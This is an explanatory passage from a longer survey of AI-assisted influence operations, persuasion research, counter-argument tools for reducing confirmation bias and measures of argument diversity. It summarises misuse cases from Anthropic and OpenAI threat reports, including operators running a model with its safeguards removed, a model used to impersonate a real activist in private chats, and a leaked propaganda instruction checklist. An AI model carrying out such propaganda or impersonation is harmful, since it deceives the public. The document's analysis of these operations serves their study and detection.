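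The table includes Anthropic's rating of each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One to Six. Ben Nimmo, who now investigates influence operations at OpenAI, devised the scale in 2020. Material in Category One stays in one community on one platform. Material in Category Four has spread from social media to outlets such as radio or newspapers, and material in Category Six has led to a policy change or a call for violence. The scale measures where material went, which is the second step, but not whether anyone believed it.

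| Who used Claude | What for | Volume or size | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts, forged government documents | Daily output for one radio station | Four |
| Four people producing content for Russian state media | Articles, captions, broadcast scripts | Unknown share of the outlets' output | Not rated |
| Staff of three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals, personas, posts | Six languages; paid promotion on over 100 channels | Three |
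| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Briefings, fake human rights reports, testimony for the UN | About 300 fake accounts | Three |
| One man or woman in rural Bangladesh | Invented news for video streams | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three |
| A French advertising agency | Slanted rewrites of real news | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Two |
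| A technology company in Istanbul | Targeting Malaysian voters, running fake accounts | About 1,000 accounts | Two |
| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonation, private conversations, news | Profiles built from over 500 channels | Two |
| A Kenyan marketer | Posts posing as spontaneous opinion | Batches of 50 | One |

The Iranian users had Claude turn government bulletins into posts that seemed to come from foreign writers or ordinary citizens. During the 2026 war between Iran, the US and Israel, they attributed false claims to American research institutes such as RAND. Anthropic found some of the material on channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, whose followers were probably already inclined to believe it.

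The Russian state-media users already had an audience. One of them, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian-language articles, and spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Another wrote captions and voice-over scripts for live television, and at least one piece aired. In one case, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to present everything as confirmed.

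The French agency reversed stances, as Arg-CTRL does, by having Claude rewrite a single news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anthropic believes the slant depended on who was paying. Investigators noticed the network when its sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

Across the nine cases, most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement. The material reached the widest audience when state media carried it. However, engagement was low partly because Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience.

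### Fake journalists, fake experts and ignored comments

*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, dated 8 October 2026, describes OpenAI's most recent cases, one Russian and one Iranian operation that relied on fronts that looked independent. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

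This was the first operation that OpenAI put in Category Five. Generated arguments seem to have contributed little to that rating. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used the model mainly to write internal reports to a superior. Much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

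The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. ChatGPT polished the articles and drafted the pitches to editors, so here a generator helped a little with reach as well as production. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though that does not show how many people read the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. The same people used the same model in both efforts, so the outlets' existing audiences probably account for much of the difference in reach.

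A Chinese operation that OpenAI exposed earlier shows a similar contrast. Its social media posts against the dissident Cai Xia got minimal engagement, but Latin American media published its long articles criticising the US, possibly for a fee. The articles received a Category Four rating, although OpenAI could not establish how many people read them.

Mass commenting has also drawn little engagement elsewhere. OpenAI examined an operation that tried to flood Facebook comment sections and found that no comment got more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and most got none. It rated the operation Category Two because it ran on several platforms with little sign that real people picked up its content. Anthropic found no wider audience for the Bangladeshi operation either but rated it Category Three, so the two companies' ratings are not strictly comparable.

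View counts can make an operation look more influential than other measures do. According to OpenAI, a Russian operation with an AI newsreader collected about 255,000 views on YouTube for 50 videos. But its main account on X had 172 followers, and nobody appears to have reshared the videos or cited them in the media.

Influence operators do not always need a generator to produce articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to promote a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the community's website were copied from other publications. The campaign reached relatively small audiences.

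### One site before and after it adopted AI

Threat reports show how operators used a model, but not what they would have done without it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, before and after it began using one. The site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word until 20 September 2023, when it started using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them. The date is fairly certain because an article from that day included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

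Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, an average of 94 a day. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. The researchers used the busier period because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the gain. They could not rule out that the operation made other changes at the same time.

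*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts the output of Russia's Internet Research Agency during the 2016 US election at almost 1,000 items a week, from a team of 400. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week, but the number of people behind it is unknown. Before it used a language model, the site could already produce much of that output with little effort by copying other people's articles. The model gave it wording that a search engine could not trace to another site.

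The model also let the site draw on more sources. Before the switch, it relied on a few partisan outlets whose articles already had the slant it wanted. Afterwards, it could take a story from Fox News or translate one from Russian state media, and add the slant when rewriting it. One leaked note described an article as favouring Republicans and Trump over Democrats and Biden. The operators also had a model score stories for importance, presumably to decide which ones to use.

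Wack and colleagues report that the range of topics widened. They measured this with entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of an article that a topic-sorting program assigns to topic i. An article on a single topic scores zero, and a more even mixture scores higher. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is weaker evidence of breadth than it seems, because it averages the scores of individual articles. A site that ran one article on each of 28 topics would score zero. A separate test did find a clear change in subject matter, with more on crime and guns even after allowing for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

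In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones, and readers found the site no less credible. The operators therefore more than doubled their output without a measurable loss of quality. The researchers asked participants to read the articles, so the experiment did not measure how many people would have come across them on their own.

Some DC Weekly stories reached a large audience, including a false report that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated that report on social media, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted fictions, and think the site's many rewritten news articles served mainly to make it look real. If so, a text generator can help an operation succeed even when hardly anyone reads the articles it produces.

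### Instructions left in the text

A later campaign made the same kind of mistake as DC Weekly on a larger scale. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 French articles dated December 2024 to December 2025 from 84 websites that posed as news outlets. The sites belonged to a pro-Russian operation that investigators call Storm-1516. On 50 of the sites, at least one article still contained text that the operation's model had addressed to its operators.

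The researchers used another model to find these leaks, and it flagged 238 articles, or 9%. In 115 of them, the generator commented on its task, for example by noting that the original article did not mention President Macron. In 81 it adopted a role, usually an expert with over 30 years of experience, and in 42 it switched to English. Nobody compared the model's results with human readers' judgments, so the counts are approximate.

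One article ended with a complete checklist on which the model had reported its compliance with ten instructions. They told it to:

- extract the source article and rewrite it in French, changing the wording but keeping the essence and the people in it;
- remove mentions of other media and add nobody the original did not mention;
- condemn Macron, Ukraine's president and Ukraine's military leadership;
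- dwell on France's economic problems if the article touched on them;
- present Putin positively.

This is controllable argument generation with a plain-language instruction instead of a control code. The instructions set the stance towards each person and specify the economy as the aspect, while the topic comes from the article the operators feed in. In another article, a report on the theft of expensive bicycles became an accusation that Macron's government had worsened an economic crisis.

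Icard and colleagues then looked for signs of the instructions across the whole collection, comparing it with 2,385 articles from the mainstream French press. On average, 11% of the sentences in a propaganda article contained quotations, compared with 32% in the press, which fits the instruction to remove other media. The propaganda was also more negative, especially towards the end. About 10% of its articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in the press. The two collections differ in purpose as well as authorship, so the instructions may not explain all of these differences.

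To identify the model, the researchers relied on a tendency of language models to change machine-written text less than human text when rewriting it. They had seven models rewrite both collections and scored each result by

similarity = 1 − (number of character edits) / (length of the longer text).

Insikt Group, the threat research division of the security company Recorded Future, had attributed the campaign to versions of Meta's Llama 3 that the operators ran themselves, some with the safeguards removed. All three suspected versions changed the propaganda less than the press articles, as expected. But so did two models that nobody suspected, and the pattern was strongest for one of them, Mistral. The test is therefore better evidence that a language model wrote the propaganda than it is of which model did.

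If Insikt Group is right, no AI company could have seen this campaign's articles being written or closed the campaign's accounts. The reports by OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore not include any operation of this kind. Icard and colleagues did not measure how many people read the articles.

### Why large effects have not appeared

Models out-argue trained debaters in experiments, but none of these operations has been shown to affect public opinion. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) recall predictions that AI would make influence operations more sophisticated and deceptive, but the campaigns they examined mainly became faster and larger. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) says AI could raise both quantity and quality, but considers the effect on public opinion an open question.

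Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts the experimental results but doubts that they will matter as much as some people fear. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), he argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, gives a more sceptical estimate of the models' persuasive ability, placing current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments, which took place in contrived conditions.

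This disagreement is partly about what "persuasion" means. Linch counts attracting attention, building relationships and deceiving people as forms of persuasion, so a model that nobody listens to is a poor persuader in Linch's sense. Simon treats attention as a separate obstacle. Both would predict that a chatbot could win most of its arguments in a laboratory and still change few votes. They could disagree about what happens if a platform or a broadcaster gives the model an audience, because Simon's main obstacle would be gone.

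The threat reports support Simon's emphasis on attention. Operators' material spread when they had a radio station or an established publication, but mostly did not when they relied on new accounts. The covert experiment on Reddit's ChangeMyView is also consistent with this emphasis, because its generated replies persuaded people who had asked strangers to argue with them. Linch considers the experiment more realistic than laboratory studies because its accounts lied freely, as a real operator would. However, it provides little evidence about people who have not invited an argument.

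A related explanation is that few people choose to discuss politics with a campaign's chatbot, a problem the experiments avoided by paying participants. The observed operations provide little evidence about this explanation, because nearly all of them published articles, posts and comments rather than holding conversations. Conversations are probably more persuasive than single messages, so the operations' poor results do not show how persuasive a chatbot could be with a willing listener.

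The exception is the operation linked to the Iranian opposition. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist, imitate his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. These conversations drew on the trust people place in someone they know, which was absent from the experiments with strangers. Anthropic has not measured whether the contacts changed their views.

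The fading of the effect over time is a weaker explanation. Most of the effect in the experiments was gone after a month, so a campaign that stopped well before polling day could lose much of what it had gained, which could hide an early success. But fading cannot explain why so many posts drew no reaction on the day they appeared, and an operation that publishes daily could renew its effect before it wore off.

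### What a missing effect would look like

Even a successful operation would be hard to see in opinion polls. Suppose one reaches 5% of voters and changes the vote of 2% of those it reaches. It then moves

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

of the electorate, or 0.1 percentage points. In a close race with 5 million voters, those 5,000 people could decide the result. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. For a difference of 0.1 points between two polls to equal its own margin of error, each poll would need about

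n = 0.5 × (1.96 / 0.001)² ≈ 1.9 million people.

Even then, the polls would not show whether the operation or something else had caused the change. Researchers face the same difficulty with operations that certainly had an audience. The Internet Research Agency's posts reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users around the 2016 election, and researchers still dispute their effect.

How much a failure to find an effect counts against its existence depends on the ratio

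p(nothing found | effect) / p(nothing found | no effect).

A national poll is about as likely to find nothing if opinion shifted by 0.1 points as if it didn't shift at all. Finding nothing should therefore barely change people's view of whether a shift occurred.

Engagement with individual posts is different because investigators can count it. If a commenting campaign that influenced people would draw visible reactions 90% of the time, and one that influenced nobody would never draw any, then a lack of reactions is one-tenth as likely for the first as for the second. Someone who started at even odds should therefore end at 10 to 1 against an effect. This is fairly good evidence that the ignored comments and the account with 172 followers had no effect, though some people may read a comment and be influenced without replying.

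Engagement figures can also overstate an operation's effect. The platform built in Istanbul let its users set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million.

None of this evidence covers undetected operations. Companies see only the users of their own models, so an operation that runs a downloaded model and is careful not to leave instructions in its articles may never be reported. Linch's inference from the lack of visible effects is therefore reasonable for a large shift in opinion, which would be hard to miss, but much weaker for a small one.

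### The US midterm elections of November 2026

There is little published evidence on AI persuasion in the midterms, and all of it predates the vote. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts of Chinese origin that joined American arguments about data centres and tariffs. The operators tried to exploit real worries about energy prices and the local effects of data centres. One cluster of accounts also spread a false claim that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI found that most of that cluster's posts drew little or no observable engagement.

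Nimmo told CyberScoop that this was a foreign operation joining an existing domestic debate with fake accounts posing as Americans. OpenAI rated the campaigns Categories One and Two. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI is not neutral, since it has been raising money to build data centres. It also notes that OpenAI does not claim foreign propaganda is driving Americans' opposition to them.

The French agency's network also targeted American readers but drew little engagement. Anthropic's cases end in August 2026 and OpenAI's October report came out almost four weeks before election day, so neither covers the end of the campaign, when persuasion has the least time to fade. Both also concentrate on covert operations, so a candidate's campaign that openly used a model to write its messages would not appear in them.

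## Counter-arguments as a remedy for confirmation bias

Controllable argument generation can show readers the case against what they already believe, using the same control that lets a propagandist rewrite a story with the opposite slant. Schiller and colleagues give this as one of the main benefits of Arg-CTRL. Their ethics statement describes confirmation bias, also called myside bias, as an ever-present tendency to ignore opposing arguments. They suggest that a generator could reduce this bias by automatically providing a counter-argument to every argument in a text.

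That is a claim about debiasing, which means reducing a systematic error in judgement. It has four premises:

1. People neglect arguments against what they believe.
2. A generator can supply those arguments for any text.
3. People who meet the arguments will weigh them.
4. Weighing them improves people's judgement.

Schiller and colleagues showed only that a generator can write such replies, not what the replies do to a reader.

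### Neglect of the other side

Researchers can measure myside bias by asking people for reasons on both sides of a question, such as whether people should be allowed to sell their organs, and counting the reasons for each side. People usually list more reasons for their own position than against it.

Another way is to keep the facts the same and change whose interests are at stake. In one experiment, Americans read that a particular German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Among others who read the same statistic about an American car, the Ford Explorer, only 51% thought Germany should ban it.

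Schiller and colleagues cite a review by psychologists who found that intelligence offers little protection against confirmation bias. Across 15 policy questions, more able participants never showed less bias, though most of this research used university students, whose abilities vary less than the general population's. More able people do reason better about unwelcome conclusions when told to set their opinions aside, so they seem to have the skill but not to notice when they need it. Any counter-argument shown next to a text might remind them to use it.

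People may list few opposing reasons because they don't know any or because they don't look for them. A generator solves the first problem, but someone who doesn't want to hear the other side can ignore a generated argument as easily as any other.

Confirmation bias may also be useful. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (2025) treats it as a resource for deliberation. In a group, people with opposing biases can each build the strongest case for their own side.

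### What a generated reply leaves out

A current general-purpose model can write a counter-argument on almost any topic, but the user has to ask for one. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) reports that the accuracy of models' answers varies strongly with the slant of the question. Someone who asks a model why nuclear power is so dangerous has already suggested the answer, and may get more support for their view. A tool that detects the stance of a text and reverses it does not depend on the user asking a fair question.

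Schiller's method has a different weakness because it keeps the aspect fixed. A writer who opposes nuclear power because of waste and cost will get replies about waste and cost. The replies will never mention carbon emissions, because the aspect detector can find only what is already in the text. The method therefore challenges the writer's arguments but does not reveal the considerations they overlooked, which may be where their bias does the most harm.

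The counter-argument also has to be sound. Arg-CTRL generated the claim that spent fuel rods are not very radioactive. This would mislead readers who believed it, and readers who knew it was false might conclude that supporters of nuclear power have no better arguments.

### Considering the opposite

A 1979 experiment suggests that people don't weigh opposing evidence fairly even when they are shown it. *Knowledge through social networks* recounts that participants read two invented studies on capital punishment, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Although everyone read the same mixed evidence, their beliefs moved further apart.

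*I Am Right, You Are Wrong* reports a similar pattern in how people judged research on violent video games. Those who believed the games cause harm rated the quality of a study that supported that view at 4.71 on average, and that of a study that found no effect at 3.21. Sceptics rated the same two studies at 3.36 and 4.15.

It can be reasonable to trust an unwelcome study less. Take someone who is 90% sure that capital punishment deters murder. Suppose that half of all studies are sound and report the truth, and that the other half are flawed and report either result by chance. The probability that a study finding no deterrence is sound is then

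(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 17%,

compared with 64% for a study that finds deterrence. But the unwelcome study should still reduce this person's confidence, from 90% to 75%. If they read one study of each kind, the two should cancel out and leave them at 90%. In this simple model, nothing justifies becoming more certain after reading both.

Lord, Preston and Lepper (1984), in *Considering the opposite: A corrective strategy for social judgment*, tested a remedy in two experiments with 150 participants. One experiment examined how people assess new evidence on a social issue, and the other examined how they test their impression of someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to consider the opposite. For a study on capital punishment, this meant asking whether they would have judged its methods the same way if it had reached the other conclusion. They told others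 to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

Asking people to consider the opposite corrected the bias more than asking them to be fair did. This is probably because people who are asked to be fair think they already are, while a specific question gives them something to check. The effect also appeared without instructions, when the materials made the opposite possibility easier to notice. A generated counter-argument resembles those materials, but it gives the reader a finished argument, whereas the instruction made people work out the opposing case themselves.

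Considering the opposite does not always work. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested it against anchoring, the tendency of an initial figure to pull later judgements towards it. Participants who had seen a high score for a supplier's past performance rated its costs a little less generously if they considered the opposite, but their ratings of its service did not clearly change. Their stated likelihood of using the supplier again fell from 74% to 68%. These differences are statistically significant only under a test for a change in the predicted direction alone.

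### Opposing views that nobody requested

A tool that adds counter-arguments to everything people read would expose them to views they had not asked to see. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, tested this kind of exposure on Twitter. They surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans, then offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media and campaign groups on the other side. Participants gave their views on ten policy statements before and after the month, and the researchers combined the answers into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

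Republicans invited to follow the liberal account became 0.12 points more conservative. Democrats invited to follow the conservative account became 0.02 points more liberal, a change indistinguishable from zero.

Bail and colleagues also estimate an effect of 0.60 points for Republicans who could answer every question about the messages. This looks like evidence that closer attention made the backlash worse, but it comes largely from the method. The estimate assumes that the whole effect came from people who complied, and so in essence divides the average effect by their share of the group. Of the 316 Republicans who got the offer, 181 followed the account throughout, which gives

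0.12 / (181 / 316) ≈ 0.21,

close to the 0.19 the researchers report. Only 53 answered every question, so the same effect divided by their smaller share gives a much larger number.

The cause of the backlash is unknown. Bail and colleagues point out that participants saw more political content of every kind, and prominent political figures hold more extreme views than most voters. A month of messages from the other party's politicians also differs greatly from a reasoned reply to something one has just written.

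Backlash is possible but far from inevitable, as other experiments on social media had different results. During the 2020 US election, an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users reduced the content that some of them saw from like-minded sources by about a third. According to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, these users saw more from the other side, but the change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including how extreme their politics were and whether they believed false claims. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* cites another experiment, in which two months of news from opposing outlets on Facebook reduced people's hostility towards the other side.

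People can also remove what they don't want to see. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* describes field experiments in which automated accounts with a visible political leaning followed randomly chosen users. As the title indicates, users help keep the two political sides apart by blocking accounts from the opposing side. Users could similarly switch off a counter-argument tool they didn't want.

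### Asking for a counter-argument

People who ask for the case against their own view usually have a use for it. A student wants to anticipate an examiner's objections, and a politician wants to prepare for an opponent. They therefore have a reason to look for the counter-argument's strongest point instead of its weakest. The counter-argument also addresses an argument they made, and it doesn't come from a politician they already dislike. The messages in Bail's experiment met none of these conditions, so the result is weak evidence of how people respond to counter-arguments they request.

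People who use a tool that gives counter-arguments only on request are probably those who need it least. If they hold more balanced views than other people, they may have done so before they used the tool. To measure its effect, researchers would have to recruit people who want a counter-argument and give one to only some of them at random. The result would still not apply to people who never ask for one.

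### Debunking conspiracy theories

The best evidence that tailored counter-arguments can change entrenched beliefs comes from a study of people who agreed to a conversation but hadn't asked to be corrected. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

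MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) describes a procedure in which participants explained in their own words a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their evidence for it. The model, instructed to persuade them that the theory was false, then answered that evidence in a conversation that lasted 8.4 minutes on average. As in Schiller's method, the replies addressed the same aspect of the topic as the arguments they answered, but here the believer could respond.

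Belief fell by about 20%, which would take someone from 80 to about 64 on a 100-point scale. One in four participants no longer believed the theory afterwards. Belief also fell, though by less, among people who considered the theory central to their view of the world. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too.

The effect had not diminished two months later, but in the experiments on political opinions, more than half of the effect had disappeared after one month. This may be because voters keep hearing arguments from both parties, while a believer who learns that a piece of evidence is wrong has no reason to return to it.

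In 2026 *Science*, which had published the research, attached an expression of concern to it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had screened participants inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 participants in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Across both experiments, 2,044 participants had complete ratings from before and after the conversation. The corrected estimate is still a reduction of about 20%, which remained after two months.

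The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The errors therefore damaged the record of the research more than its conclusion.

Later experiments extended the method to other beliefs and conditions. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced such beliefs in an experiment with 1,224 American believers. Participants who began with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to see them more favourably. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the method works even when people think they are talking to a human, so it doesn't depend on a special trust in machines.

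The method can also work on theories that are only days old, when there is less evidence to cite. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested it on 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can counter such theories as they emerge.

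### Help with writing an essay

The debunking models were instructed to persuade people. A writing assistant that offers arguments without trying to change the user's mind is closer to what Schiller and colleagues proposed for students. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied how much time people had to write an argumentative essay and when they could use a language model.

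When they had enough time, participants who got the model only late in the task wrote essays with less myside bias than those who never had it, and they made about as many arguments. Of the 48 people with late access, 15 became less one-sided once they had the model. Eight of those 15 had begun with only arguments against the proposal, and they added about two arguments in favour that had also appeared in the model's answers.

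People who had the model from the start saw more valid arguments, and their essays overlapped more with its answers, but they seemed to deliberate less for themselves. Late access worked best, which fits the research on considering the opposite, since a writer who has already worked out a position can test the counter-arguments against it. Even so, two-thirds of the group with late access did not become less one-sided.

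It is also hard to tell whether the 15 thought differently or only wrote differently. A student can copy two opposing arguments into an essay because teachers reward balance, without giving those arguments any weight.

### When a change of mind counts as debiasing

A counter-argument that changes a reader's mind may have persuaded them without reducing their bias. If it turns an opponent of nuclear power into a supporter, it has done what a campaigner would use the generator to do. Costello and colleagues showed in 2026 that the same kind of conversation can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Calling one change debiasing and the other manipulation requires a standard other than the size or direction of the shift.

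For factual beliefs, the obvious standard is accuracy. Suppose a resident is 80% sure that nuclear power causes more deaths per unit of electricity than coal. It causes far fewer, because air pollution from coal kills so many people. A common way to score such a belief is

error = (stated probability − truth)²,

where the truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The resident's error is 0.8² = 0.64. If a counter-argument lowers their confidence to 60%, the error falls to 0.36, and their judgement has improved.

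But a neighbour who is 80% sure of the correct answer can use the same tool. It shows them the death toll from Chernobyl, and their confidence also falls to 60%, which raises their error from 0.04 to 0.16. The tool did what its designers intended in both cases, but it made the neighbour's judgement worse.

Whether such a tool helps overall depends on how often people are right before they use it. The table assumes everyone starts 80% sure of their own answer and ends up 60% sure.

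| Share of people who are right | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 70% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.18 |

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, such as being right 80% of the time when they are 80% sure. The counter-argument makes the judgement of such people worse. It improves judgement on average only if fewer than 70% of those who are 80% sure are right, which means they were clearly overconfident.

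*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two ways that considering the opposite might work. People may split the difference between their first answer and the alternative, or they may feel less certain and move toward the middle of the scale. Either would help someone whose first answer was too extreme, but would make someone with a strong and correct belief less accurate.

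A tool could do better than this if its counter-arguments moved people more when they were wrong than when they were right. The debunking conversations achieved this by arguing only against conspiracy theories, which are mostly false. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* also reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false. By the standard of accuracy, the conversations debiased people as well as persuading them. But the researchers had decided beforehand which side was right, whereas a tool that automatically takes the opposite side does so whether or not that side is right.

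A tool that offers counter-arguments is fairly easy to test when the question has a known answer. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), one group read an AI's argument for each of two possible answers before questioning the AI, and participants in every group gave a probability for each answer at the end. Researchers can score those probabilities for accuracy and calibration instead of counting how many people changed sides.

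### School uniforms

No score of this kind is available for whether a school should require uniforms. A parent might oppose uniforms because they are expensive and suppress individuality, and then read Arg-CTRL's replies to those two points.

Part of this dispute is factual. The parent can look up what the uniform costs, and if they had thought it was three times the real price, the correction improves their judgement. Whether uniforms reduce bullying is also a factual question, though a harder one. But the parent might accept all the facts and still care more about children choosing their own clothes than about a sense of unity. If the reply changes that preference, there is no right answer to check the new preference against. The reply has persuaded the parent, but calling this debiasing would assume that opposing uniforms was an error.

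Other standards can still apply to a value dispute, such as whether the parent can state the case for uniforms well enough that its supporters would accept it as their own. A parent who passes this test understands the view they are rejecting, even if their opinion hasn't changed. Parents should take the test after a delay and without access to the tool, because otherwise they could pass by copying its arguments.

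Another standard is consistency. If the parent dismisses a survey of 40 pupils that found uniforms help, they should also dismiss one that found the reverse. The comparison of the German and American cars applied this standard, and it revealed a bias without settling whether any car should be banned.

By these standards, a parent can become less biased and still oppose uniforms, or start to support them and be as biased as before. An experiment that measures only the average change in support for uniforms cannot show whether parents became less biased.

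### Who decides when a counter-argument appears

Even accurate and fairly worded counter-arguments can bias a debate if one side sees them more often than the other. Suppose 1,000 readers are evenly split on nuclear power, and a counter-argument changes the mind of one in ten people who see it. If a website shows counter-arguments to both sides, 50 people switch in each direction and the totals stay the same. If it shows them only to opponents, supporters end up outnumbering them 550 to 450.

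Search engines already have this kind of influence. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports an experiment in which participants saw search results that favoured one answer to whether people are born gay or choose to be. The number who chose that answer rose from 135 to 159, an increase of 17.8%. MIT Sloan suggests building debunking tools into search engines to give accurate information to people who search for conspiracy theories. The search company would then decide which beliefs count as conspiracy theories and which are merely unpopular.

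Schiller's proposal to answer every argument in a text would remove some of this discretion, but someone would still have to choose the texts. A rule that covered all texts would have its own bias, because it would give opponents of vaccination as much space as supporters. A designer could avoid this by exempting settled questions, but would then have to decide which questions are settled.

If readers choose when to see counter-arguments, the designer no longer controls this, but readers who never question their own views would never see one. A website that wants to reach these readers could show counter-arguments without being asked, and publish its rule for when they appear and how often each side receives one. Outsiders could then check whether the tool favours a side, though they might still disagree about whether it should.

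## Widening the range of arguments in a discussion

A counter-argument answers a point someone has already made, so it is little help when a whole group has overlooked something. Widening a discussion means increasing its argument diversity, which is how many different aspects and sides its arguments cover, and how evenly. Balance concerns only the sides, so five arguments for a nuclear power station and five against are balanced even if all ten are about cost. Adding speakers does not necessarily add diversity either, since a hundred residents can all make the same objection about nuclear waste.

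New wording can also be mistaken for a new argument. *More Is Not More* (2026) examines how varied the opinions of simulated people are. Its human judges had to ignore differences in length, style and examples, and count only different positions, reasons, concerns, consequences or recommendations. One change to the simulated people slightly increased diversity on an automatic measure, but the judges did not detect the gain.

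### Measuring diversity

Entropy, which researchers used to measure the mixture of topics in DC Weekly's articles, can also measure the diversity of a set of arguments:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the arguments that rest on aspect i. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Ten arguments spread evenly over five aspects score

−5 × (0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 2.32 bits.

If eight of the ten rest on one aspect and two on another, they score

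−0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits.

Raising 2 to the power of the score gives the number of equally common aspects that would produce that score. This number is five for the first set and about 1.65 for the other, which is less varied. To account for sides as well, one can count each combination of aspect and side as a separate category.

| Ten arguments about the power station | Score for aspects | Score for aspects and sides |
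|---|---|---|
| Five aspects, with one argument for and one against on each | 2.32 | 3.32 |
| Five aspects, with two arguments against on each | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Eight against on cost, two against on waste | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Five for and five against, all on cost | 0 | 1 |

The score depends on how finely someone divides the aspects. Splitting cost into building costs and running costs would raise the score without adding an argument. The score also doesn't measure merit, so a trivial argument about the look of the cooling towers adds as much as one about carbon emissions.

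### What a generator can add

Software can detect which aspects of a topic a discussion covers, compare them with those in a larger body of text, and generate arguments about the missing ones. If no participant holds a particular position, a generator can write the case for it. It can also help someone who struggles to express an unusual view by turning their rough notes into a clear paragraph.

*ArgDiver* (Park, Yang and Park, 2019) presented an early program for generating varied arguments about a single claim. Given the claim that university education should be free, such a program should return separate arguments about the right to education, the benefit to the state and the cost. The program combined the claim with each of five vectors, which are lists of numbers with no preset meaning, and wrote one argument for each. Its users did not name the aspects to be covered, whereas users of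 the later Arg-CTRL did.

Training was supposed to give each vector a perspective of its own. For every human-written argument Y about a claim X, the program calculated how well it predicted Y with each vector m₁ to m₅, and learned only from the best:

loss = minimum over i of −log p(Y | X, mᵢ).

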